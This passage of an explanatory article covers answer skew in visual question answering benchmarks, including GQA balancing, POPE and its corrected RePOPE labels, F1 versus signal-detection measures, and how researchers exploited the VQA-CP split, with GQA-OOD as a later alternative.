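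Always answering "red" scored 80% at the start and now scores 53%. The entropy of the answers rose 78%, from 1.08 bits to 1.93. GQA's entropy rose 72%, and as this example shows, a rise of about that size can still leave one answer correct more than half the time.

Deleting questions is closely related to the reweighting in the previous section. Weighting each red question by 0.2 and each green one by 0.4 would give the same expected score as the smaller test, with less noise because it would use all 1,000 questions. But the smaller test takes less compute to run, and researchers can score it with the ordinary accuracy formula.

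Hudson and Manning cut GQA from 22.7 million questions to 1.7 million, a reduction of more than 90%. They made some of these cuts to remove near-duplicates and adjust the mix of question types, rather than to make common answers less frequent. Stanford marks each question in the released files to show whether it belongs to the balanced version, so researchers can compare that version with the larger set.

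### How well a blind model does on GQA

Hudson and Manning's abstract gives a blind score of 42.1%, while their table of results gives 41.07%. The table also shows two ways of guessing the most common answer, and a distribution score explained below:

| Method | All | Open questions | Two-choice questions | Distribution score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the global group | 28.93% | 16.52% | 42.99% | 130.86 |
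| Most common answer for the local group | 31.31% | 16.99% | 47.53% | 21.56 |
| Question-only network | 41.07% | 22.69% | 61.90% | 17.93 |
| Network with question and image | 46.55% | 31.80% | 63.26% | 7.46 |
| MAC | 54.06% | 38.91% | 71.23% | 5.34 |
| People | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.2% | – |

MAC, a model designed for questions that take several steps of reasoning, closed 27% of the gap between the blind score and the human score. This was only slightly more than the VQA v1 network, which closed 22%.

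The question-only network scored almost ten points more than a program that knew the local group, even though the algorithm had balanced those groups, so it must have found clues in the rest of the wording. Hudson and Manning describe its results on two-choice questions as "not far above chance", but that understates its score of 74.33% on questions about whether an object is present. They also found that MAC did better on longer questions, and suggested that these may contain more clues to the answer.

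The paper reports no blind score for the original 22.7 million questions, so it is unclear how much balancing lowered that score. Comparing the balanced set's blind score with the 44.26% on VQA v2 would not help, because the benchmarks have different questions and VQA v2 is scored more leniently.

### The distribution score

A model can be fairly accurate while giving only the common answers. To detect this, Hudson and Manning compare how often a model gives each answer with how often that answer is correct. Stanford's GQA website explains that the comparison uses the chi-square statistic within each local group, averaged over all the groups. In its usual form, the statistic for a group is

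$$\chi^2 = \sum_a \frac{(m_a - n_a)^2}{n_a}$$

where m<sub>a</sub> is the number of times the model gave answer a, and n<sub>a</sub> is the number of times a was correct. Suppose six apples are red and four are green. A model that always answers "red" gets 4²/6 + 4²/4 = 6.7. A model that answers "red" six times and "green" four times gets 0, the best possible score.

The second model in this example could call four of the red apples green and all four green apples red, and so be right about only two of the ten. The distribution score is therefore useful only alongside accuracy. Scores from tests of different sizes are also hard to compare, because the score grows with the number of questions. If there were 12 red apples and eight green ones, always answering "red" would score 13.3 instead of 6.7.

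Later results suggest that the distribution score does not separate good models very well. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) lists two models with the same score, 1.8, although their accuracies are 51.6% and 59.6%. The score did separate both from a question-only network, which scored 3.6. Kervadec and colleagues find the score harder to interpret than accuracy on rare answers, which they measured with their own GQA-OOD test.

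### ReasonVQA

*ReasonVQA* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2025) used a method based on GQA's to spread out the answers. Questions such as "How tall is this church?" require both the image and outside facts. A program writes them from templates and facts in Wikidata, a public database. Tran and colleagues grouped the questions by the kind of fact, such as height or country, and repeatedly removed questions with the most common answers.

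After 20 rounds, they had removed 26,100 of 78,007 questions, or about a third. They tried to take questions from images that had many, to avoid losing images altogether, but the number of images still fell from 13,300 to 8,700.

The scores of models that had not trained on ReasonVQA changed only a little:

| Model and format | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, free text | 62.8% | 60.8% |
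| Qwen2.5-VL, free text | 59.3% | 58.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl3, free text | 47.9% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, free text | 50.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o, multiple choice | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, multiple choice | 56.8% | 52.4% |

The 13 models tested on free-text answers lost about one point on average, and three improved slightly. VQA v1 models had lost six or seven points on VQA v2, but they had trained on VQA v1 and learned which answers were common in it. The models in this table had no such training set to learn from, so less of their accuracy depended on knowing the common answers.

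The remaining questions may also have been harder, or the mix of images may have changed. Tran and colleagues do not report blind scores, which would help separate these explanations. Training on ReasonVQA raised the score of one small model, PaliGemma-2-3B-Mix, from 40.1% to 66.8%. Some of that gain could come from learning the benchmark's common answers, because Tran and colleagues deliberately gave the training and test portions similar answer distributions.

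### What balancing costs

As ReasonVQA's lost images show, balancing answers can reduce coverage. Designers can protect coverage by limiting what they delete. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *FitAQA* for questions about how well people perform exercises in videos, using an optimization program to choose which questions to delete while keeping the range of videos, questions and answer options. Because of these limits, the answers are still uneven. On the questions about what is visible in the video, always choosing the option that describes correct form scores 41.1%, about the same as Qwen3-VL-8B (41.3%) and not far below Gemma-4-31B (43.4%).

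Some designers deliberately stop short of an even split between answers. *PlantExpertVQA* (2025) describes removing 139,905 question-answer pairs about plants to bring the most uneven question types to 40% "yes" and 60% "no".

GQA's method also requires designers to know what each question is about, which is easy for generated questions but hard for ones people write freely. This limits the kinds of question a benchmark can include. GQA has no "Why" questions, and none that require reading text or knowing facts outside the image. VQA v2 keeps all of these, but workers had to look for each second photograph by hand.

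Balanced tests also no longer reflect how often things occur. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that models need to learn default answers because people often leave out information that would settle a question. For example, someone who asks who the US president is usually means the current one. Hudson and Manning also consider it legitimate to guess the usual answer without better evidence, so their algorithm keeps the answers in order of frequency instead of making them equally common.

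This is mainly an argument against balancing the training data. A model can learn from ordinary photographs that bananas are usually yellow and still be tested on plenty of green ones. That test would measure whether the model answers correctly when the usual answer is wrong, but not how often it is right in everyday use.

Balancing the training data seems to help with rare answers, at least on GQA. Kervadec and colleagues trained the same model on the balanced questions and on equally large samples of the original ones. The model trained on balanced questions was only slightly more accurate overall (60.7% versus 59.8%), but the gap was larger on the rarest answers (24.6% versus 18.3%).

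### The skew that remains

GQA's groups are still uneven. Kervadec and colleagues divided each group's entropy by its highest possible value, so that a perfectly even group scores 1. Of the 132,062 balanced validation questions, 51,045 (39%) were in groups that scored below 0.9. In a group with two answers, a score below 0.9 means that one answer is correct more than about 68% of the time.

Benchmarks with generated images can also have skewed answers. In *GridVQA-X* (2026), a program places objects on a grid and writes questions about them. It is hard to fit several objects that all meet a complicated condition on a small grid, so "1" is the answer to 37.2% of one set of counting questions.

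Balancing one feature of the questions can leave patterns in combinations of features. Schwartz and Stanovsky give an example from sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a text is positive or negative. In a training set with "very good" and "not bad" marked positive, and "very bad" and "not good" marked negative, each word appears equally often under both labels. A model can still label every phrase correctly by memorizing the word pairs, without learning what "not" means. If the designers balanced the pairs too, the training set would contain nothing for a model to learn.

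Visual questions avoid part of this problem because the image still contains the answer even when the wording gives no clue. But the question and the scene together can still make one answer more likely, as when a baseball field makes a glove likely. Pairing similar photographs should weaken such clues, since both may show a baseball field, but only when the workers can find a suitable pair.

Neither method reduces object skew much. Pairing repeats questions with new photographs, so the objects asked about most in VQA v1 are still the most common in VQA v2. The new photographs also all come from COCO, which has many photographs of surfers and tennis players. GQA's algorithm evens out the answers within a group such as apple-color, but it does not require as many questions about rare objects as about apples.

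## Yes/no questions about objects that are present or absent

Whether a named object is in the picture is about the simplest visual question. It has only two answers, and benchmark designers can decide how often each one is correct, so it is useful for testing how skew affects a model and its score.

### Why agreeing looks like seeing

The workers who wrote VQA v1's questions mostly asked about things they could see, so a program that always answers "yes" does well on questions about whether something is present. Goyal and colleagues report that it scores 87% on questions beginning "Do you see a", and *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* reports that "yes" is the answer to 79% of questions beginning "Is there a".

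Suppose one program always answers "yes", while another answers correctly for 80% of present objects and 80% of absent ones. On a test where "yes" is correct 79% of the time, the first program scores 79% and the second scores 80%. On a test split evenly between "yes" and "no", the first scores 50% and the second still scores 80%.

People sometimes ask about missing things if the absence is noticeable. In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) studied the yes/no questions about VQA v1's clip-art scenes. Always answering "yes" scored 97.21% on the 61 questions beginning "Is there a fire", but always answering "no" scored 98.18% on the 22 beginning "Are there leaves on". Many scenes had trees in full leaf, but workers tended to ask about leaves only when a tree was bare.

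A program that memorized the most common answer for each four-word question opening scored 75.11%, compared with 68.67% for always answering "yes". Some of this predictability came from the clip-art library rather than the workers' habits. The library had no rain and no open doors, so the answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no".

### Editing a scene until the answer changes

Clip-art is useful here because people can edit it. Zhang and colleagues showed workers a scene, a question and its answer, and asked them to change the scene just enough to reverse the answer. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. The researchers suggested changing expressions and poses first, then moving objects, and only then adding or removing them. The new scene had to look realistic, and the question still had to make sense.

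Workers tried to edit 17,760 scenes so that the answer to a yes/no question about each one would be reversed, and succeeded on 15,623. The balanced test set combined 6,000 original scenes with 5,328 edited ones. About a fifth of its items still had no partner with the opposite answer, mostly because ten other workers disagreed with the editor about what the edited scene showed.

Zhang and colleagues then trained three networks on either the original or the balanced questions. One was blind, one received a summary of the whole scene, and one received details of the objects named in the question. All scores use VQA's lenient rule:

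| Method | Original test, original training | Original test, balanced training | Balanced test, original training | Balanced test, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed answer ("yes" on the original test, "no" on the balanced one) | 68.67% | 68.67% | 63.85% | 63.85% |
| Blind | 78.90% | 60.80% | 65.98% | 63.33% |
| Whole scene | 78.49% | 69.19% | 65.89% | 71.03% |
| Named objects | 79.20% | 72.80% | 68.08% | 74.65% |

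With the original questions for both training and testing, access to the scene made almost no difference to accuracy. Poor object recognition was not the cause, because the networks received exact descriptions of the clip-art pieces instead of pixels. With balanced questions for both, the best network beat the blind one, which had no access to the scene, by 11.3 points.

A developer relying on the original test would also have chosen the wrong training data. Training on balanced data lowered the best network's score on that test by 6.4 points, because it removed a bias that raised scores there.

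When Zhang and colleagues gave credit only when a network answered correctly for both scenes in a pair, the blind network scored zero. The best network scored 9.84% after training on the original data and 34.73% after training on the balanced data. The whole-scene network scored 23.13%, below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each scene. Presumably, the scenes in many pairs were so similar that it gave the same answer for both.

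### Training on even numbers of "yes" and "no"

The clip-art questions included some that asked about more than an object's presence, such as "Is the boy afraid of the turtle?" Kafle and Kanan tested only presence, on photographs, using TDIUC's evenly split questions. To make the absent objects plausible, they preferred ones from the same broad category as something in the picture. For a street scene, they would sooner ask about a missing truck than a missing couch.

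They took the attention-based model MCB-A and compared two ways of training it:

| Training data | Correct when the object is present | Correct when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v1 and Visual Genome | 86.3% | 11.2% |
| TDIUC | 95.02% | 92.26% |

The first version averages 48.75%, slightly worse than always answering "yes". If all its wrong answers about absent objects were "yes", it answered "yes" to 88.8% of questions about absent objects and 86.3% of questions about present ones. Its answers therefore gave no useful information about whether the object was there.

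The second version shows that the same design can do the task well, but balance may not explain all of the improvement. TDIUC's training set has roughly 460,000 questions about object presence, many with the same template wording as the test questions. Training on the same number of template questions, but with mostly "yes" answers, would show how much of the improvement came from balance.

Even when "yes" and "no" are equally common, a classifier that sees only the question can beat chance. One such classifier scored 69.06% on these questions, probably because some objects were present more often than others when a question asked about them. Adding the image raised its score only to 69.43%. The classifier added up evidence from the question and the image separately, so a dog in the photograph counted equally toward "yes" whether the question was about a dog or a truck. A network that could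 combine the two inputs scored 92.33%.

### POPE and its three kinds of absent object

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) studied object hallucination, where a model mentions something that is not in the image. They first asked five models to describe COCO photographs. For the four models whose hallucinations they analysed by frequency, about half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent of COCO's 80 categories.

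The researchers then built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) from 500 COCO photographs. It asks six questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?" about each one, three about present objects and three about absent objects. There are three versions, which choose the absent objects differently:

- The random version picks any absent objects.
- The popular version picks the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
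- The adversarial version picks the absent objects that most often accompany the ones in the photograph.

Each version has 1,500 questions with the answer "yes" and 1,500 with the answer "no". These are the results for three of the five models tested:

| Model | Absent objects | Accuracy | F1 | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Random | 88.73% | 89.29% | 55.20% |
| InstructBLIP | Popular | 81.37% | 83.45% | 62.57% |
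| InstructBLIP | Adversarial | 74.37% | 78.45% | 68.97% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Random | 77.83% | 78.86% | 54.83% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Popular | 68.30% | 72.21% | 64.10% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Adversarial | 66.60% | 71.37% | 66.67% |
| LLaVA | Random | 54.43% | 68.65% | 95.37% |
| LLaVA | Popular | 52.43% | 67.72% | 97.37% |
| LLaVA | Adversarial | 50.77% | 66.98% | 99.10% |

The present objects are the same in every version, and InstructBLIP recognized 93–94% of them each time. Its accuracy fell because it answered "yes" for more of the absent objects: 16% of the random ones, 31% of the popular ones and 45% of the adversarial ones. LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly every question, as did the two models not shown here.

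In the popular version, the absent objects all come from the few most frequent categories, so the answer to any question about a rare object is "yes". A blind model trained on similar questions could learn this pattern, although the models that Li and colleagues tested were not trained that way.

### Reading accuracy, F1 and the share of "yes" together

POPE's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects that it recognizes. A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. A model that always answers "no" has the same accuracy but an F1 of zero.

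If half of the objects are present, accuracy *a* and the share of "yes" answers *y* determine everything else:

$$\text{present objects recognized} = a + y - \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad \text{absent objects "seen"} = y - a + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

$$F_1 = 1 - \frac{2(1-a)}{1+2y}$$

For a given accuracy, a model that says "yes" more often therefore gets a higher F1. This can change which of two models comes out ahead. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, give full results for 17 open models, including these two on the adversarial version:

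| | InternVL2.5-26B | PaliGemma2-10B |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects recognized, of 1,500 | 1,402 | 1,177 |
| Absent objects "seen", of 1,500 | 361 | 77 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of "yes" answers | 58.8% | 41.8% |
| F1 | 85.9% | 85.5% |

InternVL2.5-26B's F1 is

$$1 - \frac{2 \times 0.153}{1 + 2 \times 0.588} = 85.9\%$$

and the same calculation gives 85.5% for PaliGemma2-10B. InternVL2.5-26B has the higher F1 although it made 459 mistakes to PaliGemma2-10B's 400, and it "saw" almost five times as many absent objects. That is an odd result for a test of hallucination. Accuracy puts the models in the opposite order but does not reveal that one tends to invent objects and the other to miss them. The share of "yes" answers does.

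Signal detection theory offers a way to separate ability from bias. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses it for questions about whether two photographs show the same animal. If H is the share of "yes" answers when "yes" is correct, F is the share when "no" is correct, and z is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

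A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling present objects from absent ones, and a negative c means that it leans towards "yes". InternVL2.5-26B (d′ = 2.2, c = −0.40) and PaliGemma2-10B (d′ = 2.4, c = +0.42) are about equally biased in opposite directions, but PaliGemma2-10B distinguishes the two cases slightly better. For MCB-A on TDIUC, d′ rose from −0.1 to 3.1 after retraining.

The bias in F1 also weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments for POPE. They reworded its question in four ways and found that LLaVA's F1 varied only between 66.67% and 68.65%, which they took as a sign of stability. But a model that nearly always answers "yes" will score close to 66.7% however the question is worded.

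### What wrong labels did to the rankings

POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, which contain mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein had two people check all 500 photographs and agree on new labels. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were debatable. For "no" labels, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. For instance, COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and overlooked people in the background.

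Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and dropped the debatable questions. The average F1 over the three versions then ranked the 17 models very differently:

| Model | Share of "yes" on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) |
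| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

Most of the errors were absent objects labelled as present. The old labels therefore rewarded wrong "yes" answers and penalized correct "no" answers. Correcting the labels reversed this, and the models that gained most were ones that said "yes" less often.

After the corrections, only about 43% of the questions in RePOPE have the answer "yes", so a model that answers "yes" to 50% of them is biased towards "yes". The three formulas above also no longer apply exactly.

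Label errors also exaggerate how often models wrongly report common objects, because annotators are more likely to have missed these objects. In the random version, 1.6% of the "no" labels were wrong or debatable, compared with 7.0% in the popular version and 9.5% in the adversarial one. Label errors cannot explain most of the rise in InstructBLIP's errors, which was 15 points from random to popular objects and 28 points from random to adversarial ones.

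### Whether models still lean towards "yes"

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, which researchers call acquiescence bias. Several 2023 models showed a similar bias toward "yes" on POPE, but it is no longer widespread. Of the 17 models in Neuhaus and Hein's comparison, 12 answered "yes" less than half the time on the original labels. The three LLaVA-NeXT models answered "yes" between 49% and 52% of the time, whereas the earlier LLaVA did so for nearly every question.

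Experiments with text-only models also show no consistent bias towards "yes" or "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that putting questions into a yes/no format significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the models in that study leaned towards "no" in English. Its own tests found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no".

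Even strong models can be heavily biased toward one answer when a question about an image has only two. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models whether portraits were real or AI-generated. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" 86.9% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick called nearly all of them real. The best models had a higher d′ than young adults but were biased in a way that people were not. Favoring one label is different from tending to agree, but it distorts accuracy in the same way.

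Models also accept false assumptions in questions. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (*When Prompts Override Vision*, 2026) asked about details of absent objects, such as the logo on a baseball cap when nobody in the picture was wearing one. Qwen2-VL-7B correctly answered "no" to 86.8% of direct questions about whether such objects were present, but when asked about their details, it rejected the false assumption only 59.3% of the time. For Molmo-7B-D, the figures were 61.2% and 29.1%. A test made up only of questions about presence would miss these errors.

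### Whether models still favour common objects

The corrected POPE labels allow a fairer check of whether models "see" common objects that are not there. These are the shares of absent objects that four of the 17 models wrongly said were present, calculated from Neuhaus and Hein's counts:

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 6.9% | 14.1% | 21.2% |
| Ovis2-8B | 2.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
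| InternVL2.5-78B | 2.0% | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 1.8% | 3.1% | 3.8% |

All four still favour common objects, and favour objects that suit the scene even more, though three of them make few errors of either kind. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports a smaller test of the more recent Qwen3-VL-32B, which scored 91.5% on 200 questions about random objects and 81.5% on 200 about adversarial ones.

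POPE's adversarial version does not fully separate these two tendencies, because a common object accompanies almost everything. Suppose people appear in 50% of all photographs and 60% of those with a dog, while leashes appear in 2% of all photographs and 15% of those with a dog. POPE's method would ask about a missing person before a missing leash. Khayatan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information instead, which compares how often two objects appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

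$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log\frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

When an image contains a dog, a person is only 1.2 times as likely to appear but a leash is 7.5 times as likely, so this method picks the leash. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy was 86.8% on absent objects chosen this way and 97.9% on absent objects chosen at random. For Molmo-7B-D, the figures were 61.2% and 85.6%. Objects associated with the scene therefore mislead these models even when the method corrects for how common each object is. Both are fairly small open models, so the strongest current ones may do better.

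Rare objects cause a different kind of error. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched billions of web images for ones that made a model say "yes" to an absent object. It found more of these images for rare objects than for common ones. PaliGemma, for example, answered that a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, was present in pictures of bare mountainsides. The model had trained on similar questions about the same set of objects, so it had presumably seen too few ptarmigans to learn to tell the bird from its habitat.

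This is consistent with POPE's results. POPE asks about 80 everyday object categories in ordinary photographs, where a wrong "yes" is most likely for objects that appear often. DASH searches for any images that make a model wrongly answer "yes", and these are easier to find when the model has learned little about the object.

Augustin and colleagues built a benchmark, DASH-B, from the hardest images. Ovis2-8B correctly answered "no" to 94.9% of questions about absent objects on POPE but only 44.8% on DASH-B. GPT-4o-mini, the best model they tested, scored 76.7% on DASH-B. These figures are not estimates of everyday error rates, because they chose images that two other models had already gotten wrong.

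Models also seem to recognize rare objects less well when they are present. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 100 images of specialized equipment with fewer than 500 pictures online. GPT-4 identified 32% of the equipment and Gemini 30%, while accuracy was 90% on ten images of a well-known product, AirPods Pro. *From Head to Tail* (2025) found that the questions LLaVA 1.5 got wrong on POPE and another benchmark tended to involve things that were rarer in its training data than those in questions it got right.

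Specialized equipment may also be harder to tell apart, so rarity is not the only possible explanation. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) examined how well several small models identified parts of objects and found that training frequency was not the main influence. The models often identified fairly rare parts well.

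## Tests on answers that were rare in training

A model trained on VQA v1 can learn to favor "2" as the answer to "How many" questions, and the ordinary test will not expose this habit because "2" is just as common in the test set. The model's wrong answers are better evidence of it. In *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019) examined the wrong answers two leading models gave to these questions. Many were "2", "1" or "3", which are also the most frequent answers in training.

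This evidence is suggestive but weak, because a model that uses the image can also answer "2" by miscounting three dogs. In a stronger test, relying on the training frequencies lowers the score. One such test uses a shifted-prior split, in which the common answers to a question type differ between the training and test data.

### How VQA-CP divides the questions

Agrawal and colleagues introduced the best-known shifted-prior split, VQA-CP ("changing priors"), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They made one version from VQA v1 and another from VQA v2. The answers to the official test questions are not public, so they pooled the training and validation questions and divided them again:

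1. Group the questions by opening words and accepted answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go in the same group if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question goes in a different group.
2. Take the groups one at a time, and put each in the test set unless it is already in the training set.
3. After each addition, list the words in the test groups' openings and answers that no training group contains yet. Put the unassigned group that covers the most of these words in the training set.
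4. Stop when the test set has about a third of the questions, and put all the remaining groups in the training set.

The third step exists because a model can hardly be expected to give an answer it has never seen. For example, if the "What color is the" questions with the answer "black" go to the test set, the model might still learn "black" from "What color are the" questions. In the second version, the 1,000 most frequent training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers.

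Each group of questions with the same type and answer goes entirely into either the training set or the test set, so an answer that is correct for a question type in training should never be correct for that type in the test. "Tennis" is the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions in both training sets, but the most frequent test answer is "skiing" in the first version and "baseball" in the second.

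VQA-CP v2 uses mostly the same photographs for training and testing. It draws them from the public parts of VQA v2, which contain about 123,000. About 121,000 are used in training and 98,000 in the test, so at least 96,000 appear in both. Unfamiliar photographs therefore can't explain a large loss of accuracy.

### What happened to accuracy

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each method separately on the ordinary split of VQA v2 and on VQA-CP v2. Neural module networks (NMN) assemble a network from small parts to suit each question, and stacked attention networks (SAN) focus on parts of the image in several steps.

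| Method | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 23.30 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 27.06 |
| Similar network with the image | 51.61 | 19.73 | 31.88 |
| NMN | 51.62 | 27.47 | 24.15 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 27.06 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 23.38 |

The majority baseline scores 8.76% because some annotators gave the common training answer to a test question, which earns partial credit. It would score zero if all the annotators agreed.

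SAN scores only 0.40 points higher than NMN on VQA v2, but NMN scores 2.51 points higher than SAN on VQA-CP v2, mostly because it does better on "other" questions. The ranking reverses in the same way between VQA v1 and VQA-CP v1.

MCB's accuracy fell from 77.91% to 41.01% on yes/no questions, from 37.47% to 11.96% on number questions and from 51.76% to 40.57% on the rest. A coin toss would score at least 50% on yes/no questions, so poor vision alone cannot explain the 41.01%, and the model must have been relying on how often each answer appeared in training.

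The two columns describe two copies of MCB trained on different data, and the VQA-CP data is much more skewed, so comparing them does not show how much the copy trained on VQA v2 relied on answer frequencies. In the version of VQA-CP made from VQA v1, for instance, the usual training answer to "Is there a" questions is "no" and the correct test answer is "yes". A model can get nearly all of those training questions right by answering "no", so training does little to make it use the image.

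### How researchers gamed the test

VQA-CP became the standard test for training methods meant to make models rely less on answer frequencies. Scores rose quickly, but Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that much of the progress could be an illusion. They called it an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

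The weakness comes from how VQA-CP divides the groups. Answers that are common for a question type in training are rare in the test, and the reverse, so the two sets of frequencies are nearly inverse. Suppose that 95% of the training answers to one kind of yes/no question are "no" and 5% are "yes". (A few "yes" answers can remain because annotators disagree.) A program that guesses in proportion to the inverse of these frequencies says "yes" with probability

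$$\frac{1/0.05}{1/0.05 + 1/0.95} = 95\%$$

This method needs only the opening words of the question, not the image. Teney and colleagues tried it along with some other deliberately useless methods. The last column of the table below gives accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from the training set, where the answer frequencies have not changed.

| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out questions |
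|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses, training frequencies | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 37.62 |
| Random guesses, inverted frequencies | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 |
| Ordinary network (BUTD) | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 |
| BUTD, always giving its second choice | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 |
| BUTD with random-image penalty | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 |
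| Best published score in each column | 52.01 | 72.78 | 31.12 | 47.24 | – |

Random guesses from inverted answer frequencies beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. *MUTANT* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) lists one method the comparison left out, CSS, which scored slightly higher on both, with 84.37% on yes/no questions and 49.42% on number questions. Ignoring very rare answers raised the program's number score, because it left "1", "2" and "3" as the only numbers the program could guess. On the "other" questions, the program had 1,100 answers to choose from and favoured the rarest of them, so it was almost never right.

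The published scores imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions, 15% are number questions and 56% are other kinds. With that mix, a program that guessed on the yes/no and number questions and used the best published method on the rest would score about 58%, six points more than the best published method in the comparison.

### Three faults in the experiments

Most published methods exploited how VQA-CP was made. Some pushed a model away from the answers that the question suggested, which helps when the test frequencies are reversed. At least one used the question-type labels that had defined the groups. Such methods may do nothing about other kinds of skew, such as a link between an object in the picture and an answer.

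Researchers also tuned their methods on the test set, because VQA-CP has no validation set. The random-image penalty in the table shows how much this can matter. It gives the network extra copies of the training questions with the wrong pictures, and penalizes it for giving the original answers. A setting called the weight controls the size of the penalty:

| Weight | VQA-CP test | Held-out questions |
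|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38.82 | 64.73 |
| 5 | 51.15 | 59.28 |
| 12 | 55.37 | 54.24 |

The held-out questions alone give no reason to choose a weight of 12. Nearly all of that weight's 16.6-point gain on the test comes from the questions that are easiest to game. Based on the shares above, yes/no questions contribute about 11.9 points, number questions 4.5 and "other" questions 0.1.

The third fault was that the usual check for harm to ordinary accuracy understated the harm. Researchers usually trained a fresh copy of the model on VQA v2 and tested it there. "Yes" and "no" are about equally common in VQA v2, so inverting their frequencies changes little. In this check, a network with a penalty weight of 12 scored 57.24%, only 2.7 points below the network with no penalty. The copy trained on VQA-CP lost 10.5 points on the held-out questions.

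Teney and colleagues still considered VQA-CP useful, but recommended that researchers test a single trained model on both the VQA-CP test set and 8,000 held-out training questions. They also advised basing conclusions on the "other" questions, where blind guessing hardly ever works, and averaging several training runs when improvements are small. For future benchmarks, they recommended several splits with different kinds and degrees of shift, so that a method designed for one split gains little overall.

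The held-out questions only partly solve the tuning problem. They have the same answer frequencies as the training data, so researchers can use them to measure how much accuracy a method loses at those frequencies, but not to find which settings will work best when the frequencies change.

### GQA-OOD: separate scores for common and rare answers

Kervadec and colleagues built GQA-OOD ("out of distribution") by reorganizing GQA's validation and test questions and leaving its training set unchanged. A model therefore learns from GQA's usual answer frequencies, and its accuracy is reported separately for common and rare answers.

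GQA-OOD uses only those of GQA's local groups, such as questions about the color of apples, whose answers are unevenly distributed. Within each group, an answer belongs to the tail if it is correct for no more than 1.2 times the average number of questions per answer. Suppose 100 questions about roses have the answers red (60), white (18), pink (12), yellow (6) and blue (4). The average is 20 and the limit is 24, so red is the head and the other four colors are the tail. A multiplier of 0.3 would leave only yellow and blue in the tail.

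The test portion has 1,733 head questions and 1,063 tail questions. The first two methods in this table do not use the image:

| Method | All | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the global group | 21.6 | 24.1 | 17.8 |
| Question only | 30.7 | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| BUTD | 46.4 | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| BAN4 | 50.2 | 51.9 | 47.2 |
| MCAN | 50.8 | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| MMN | 52.7 | 55.5 | 48.0 |
| LXMERT | 54.6 | 57.7 | 49.8 |

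Every method scores higher on the head than on the tail. For the models that use the image, the gaps are only five to eight points, small compared with the losses on VQA-CP. Some of the tail answers are not very rare, as in the white roses example. With about a thousand tail questions, each tail score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BAN4's narrow lead over MCAN on the tail could easily be due to chance.

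The gap grows when the tail includes only rarer answers. On the validation questions, LXMERT gave a head answer to 25% of the tail questions when the multiplier was 1.2 and 42% when it was 0.3.

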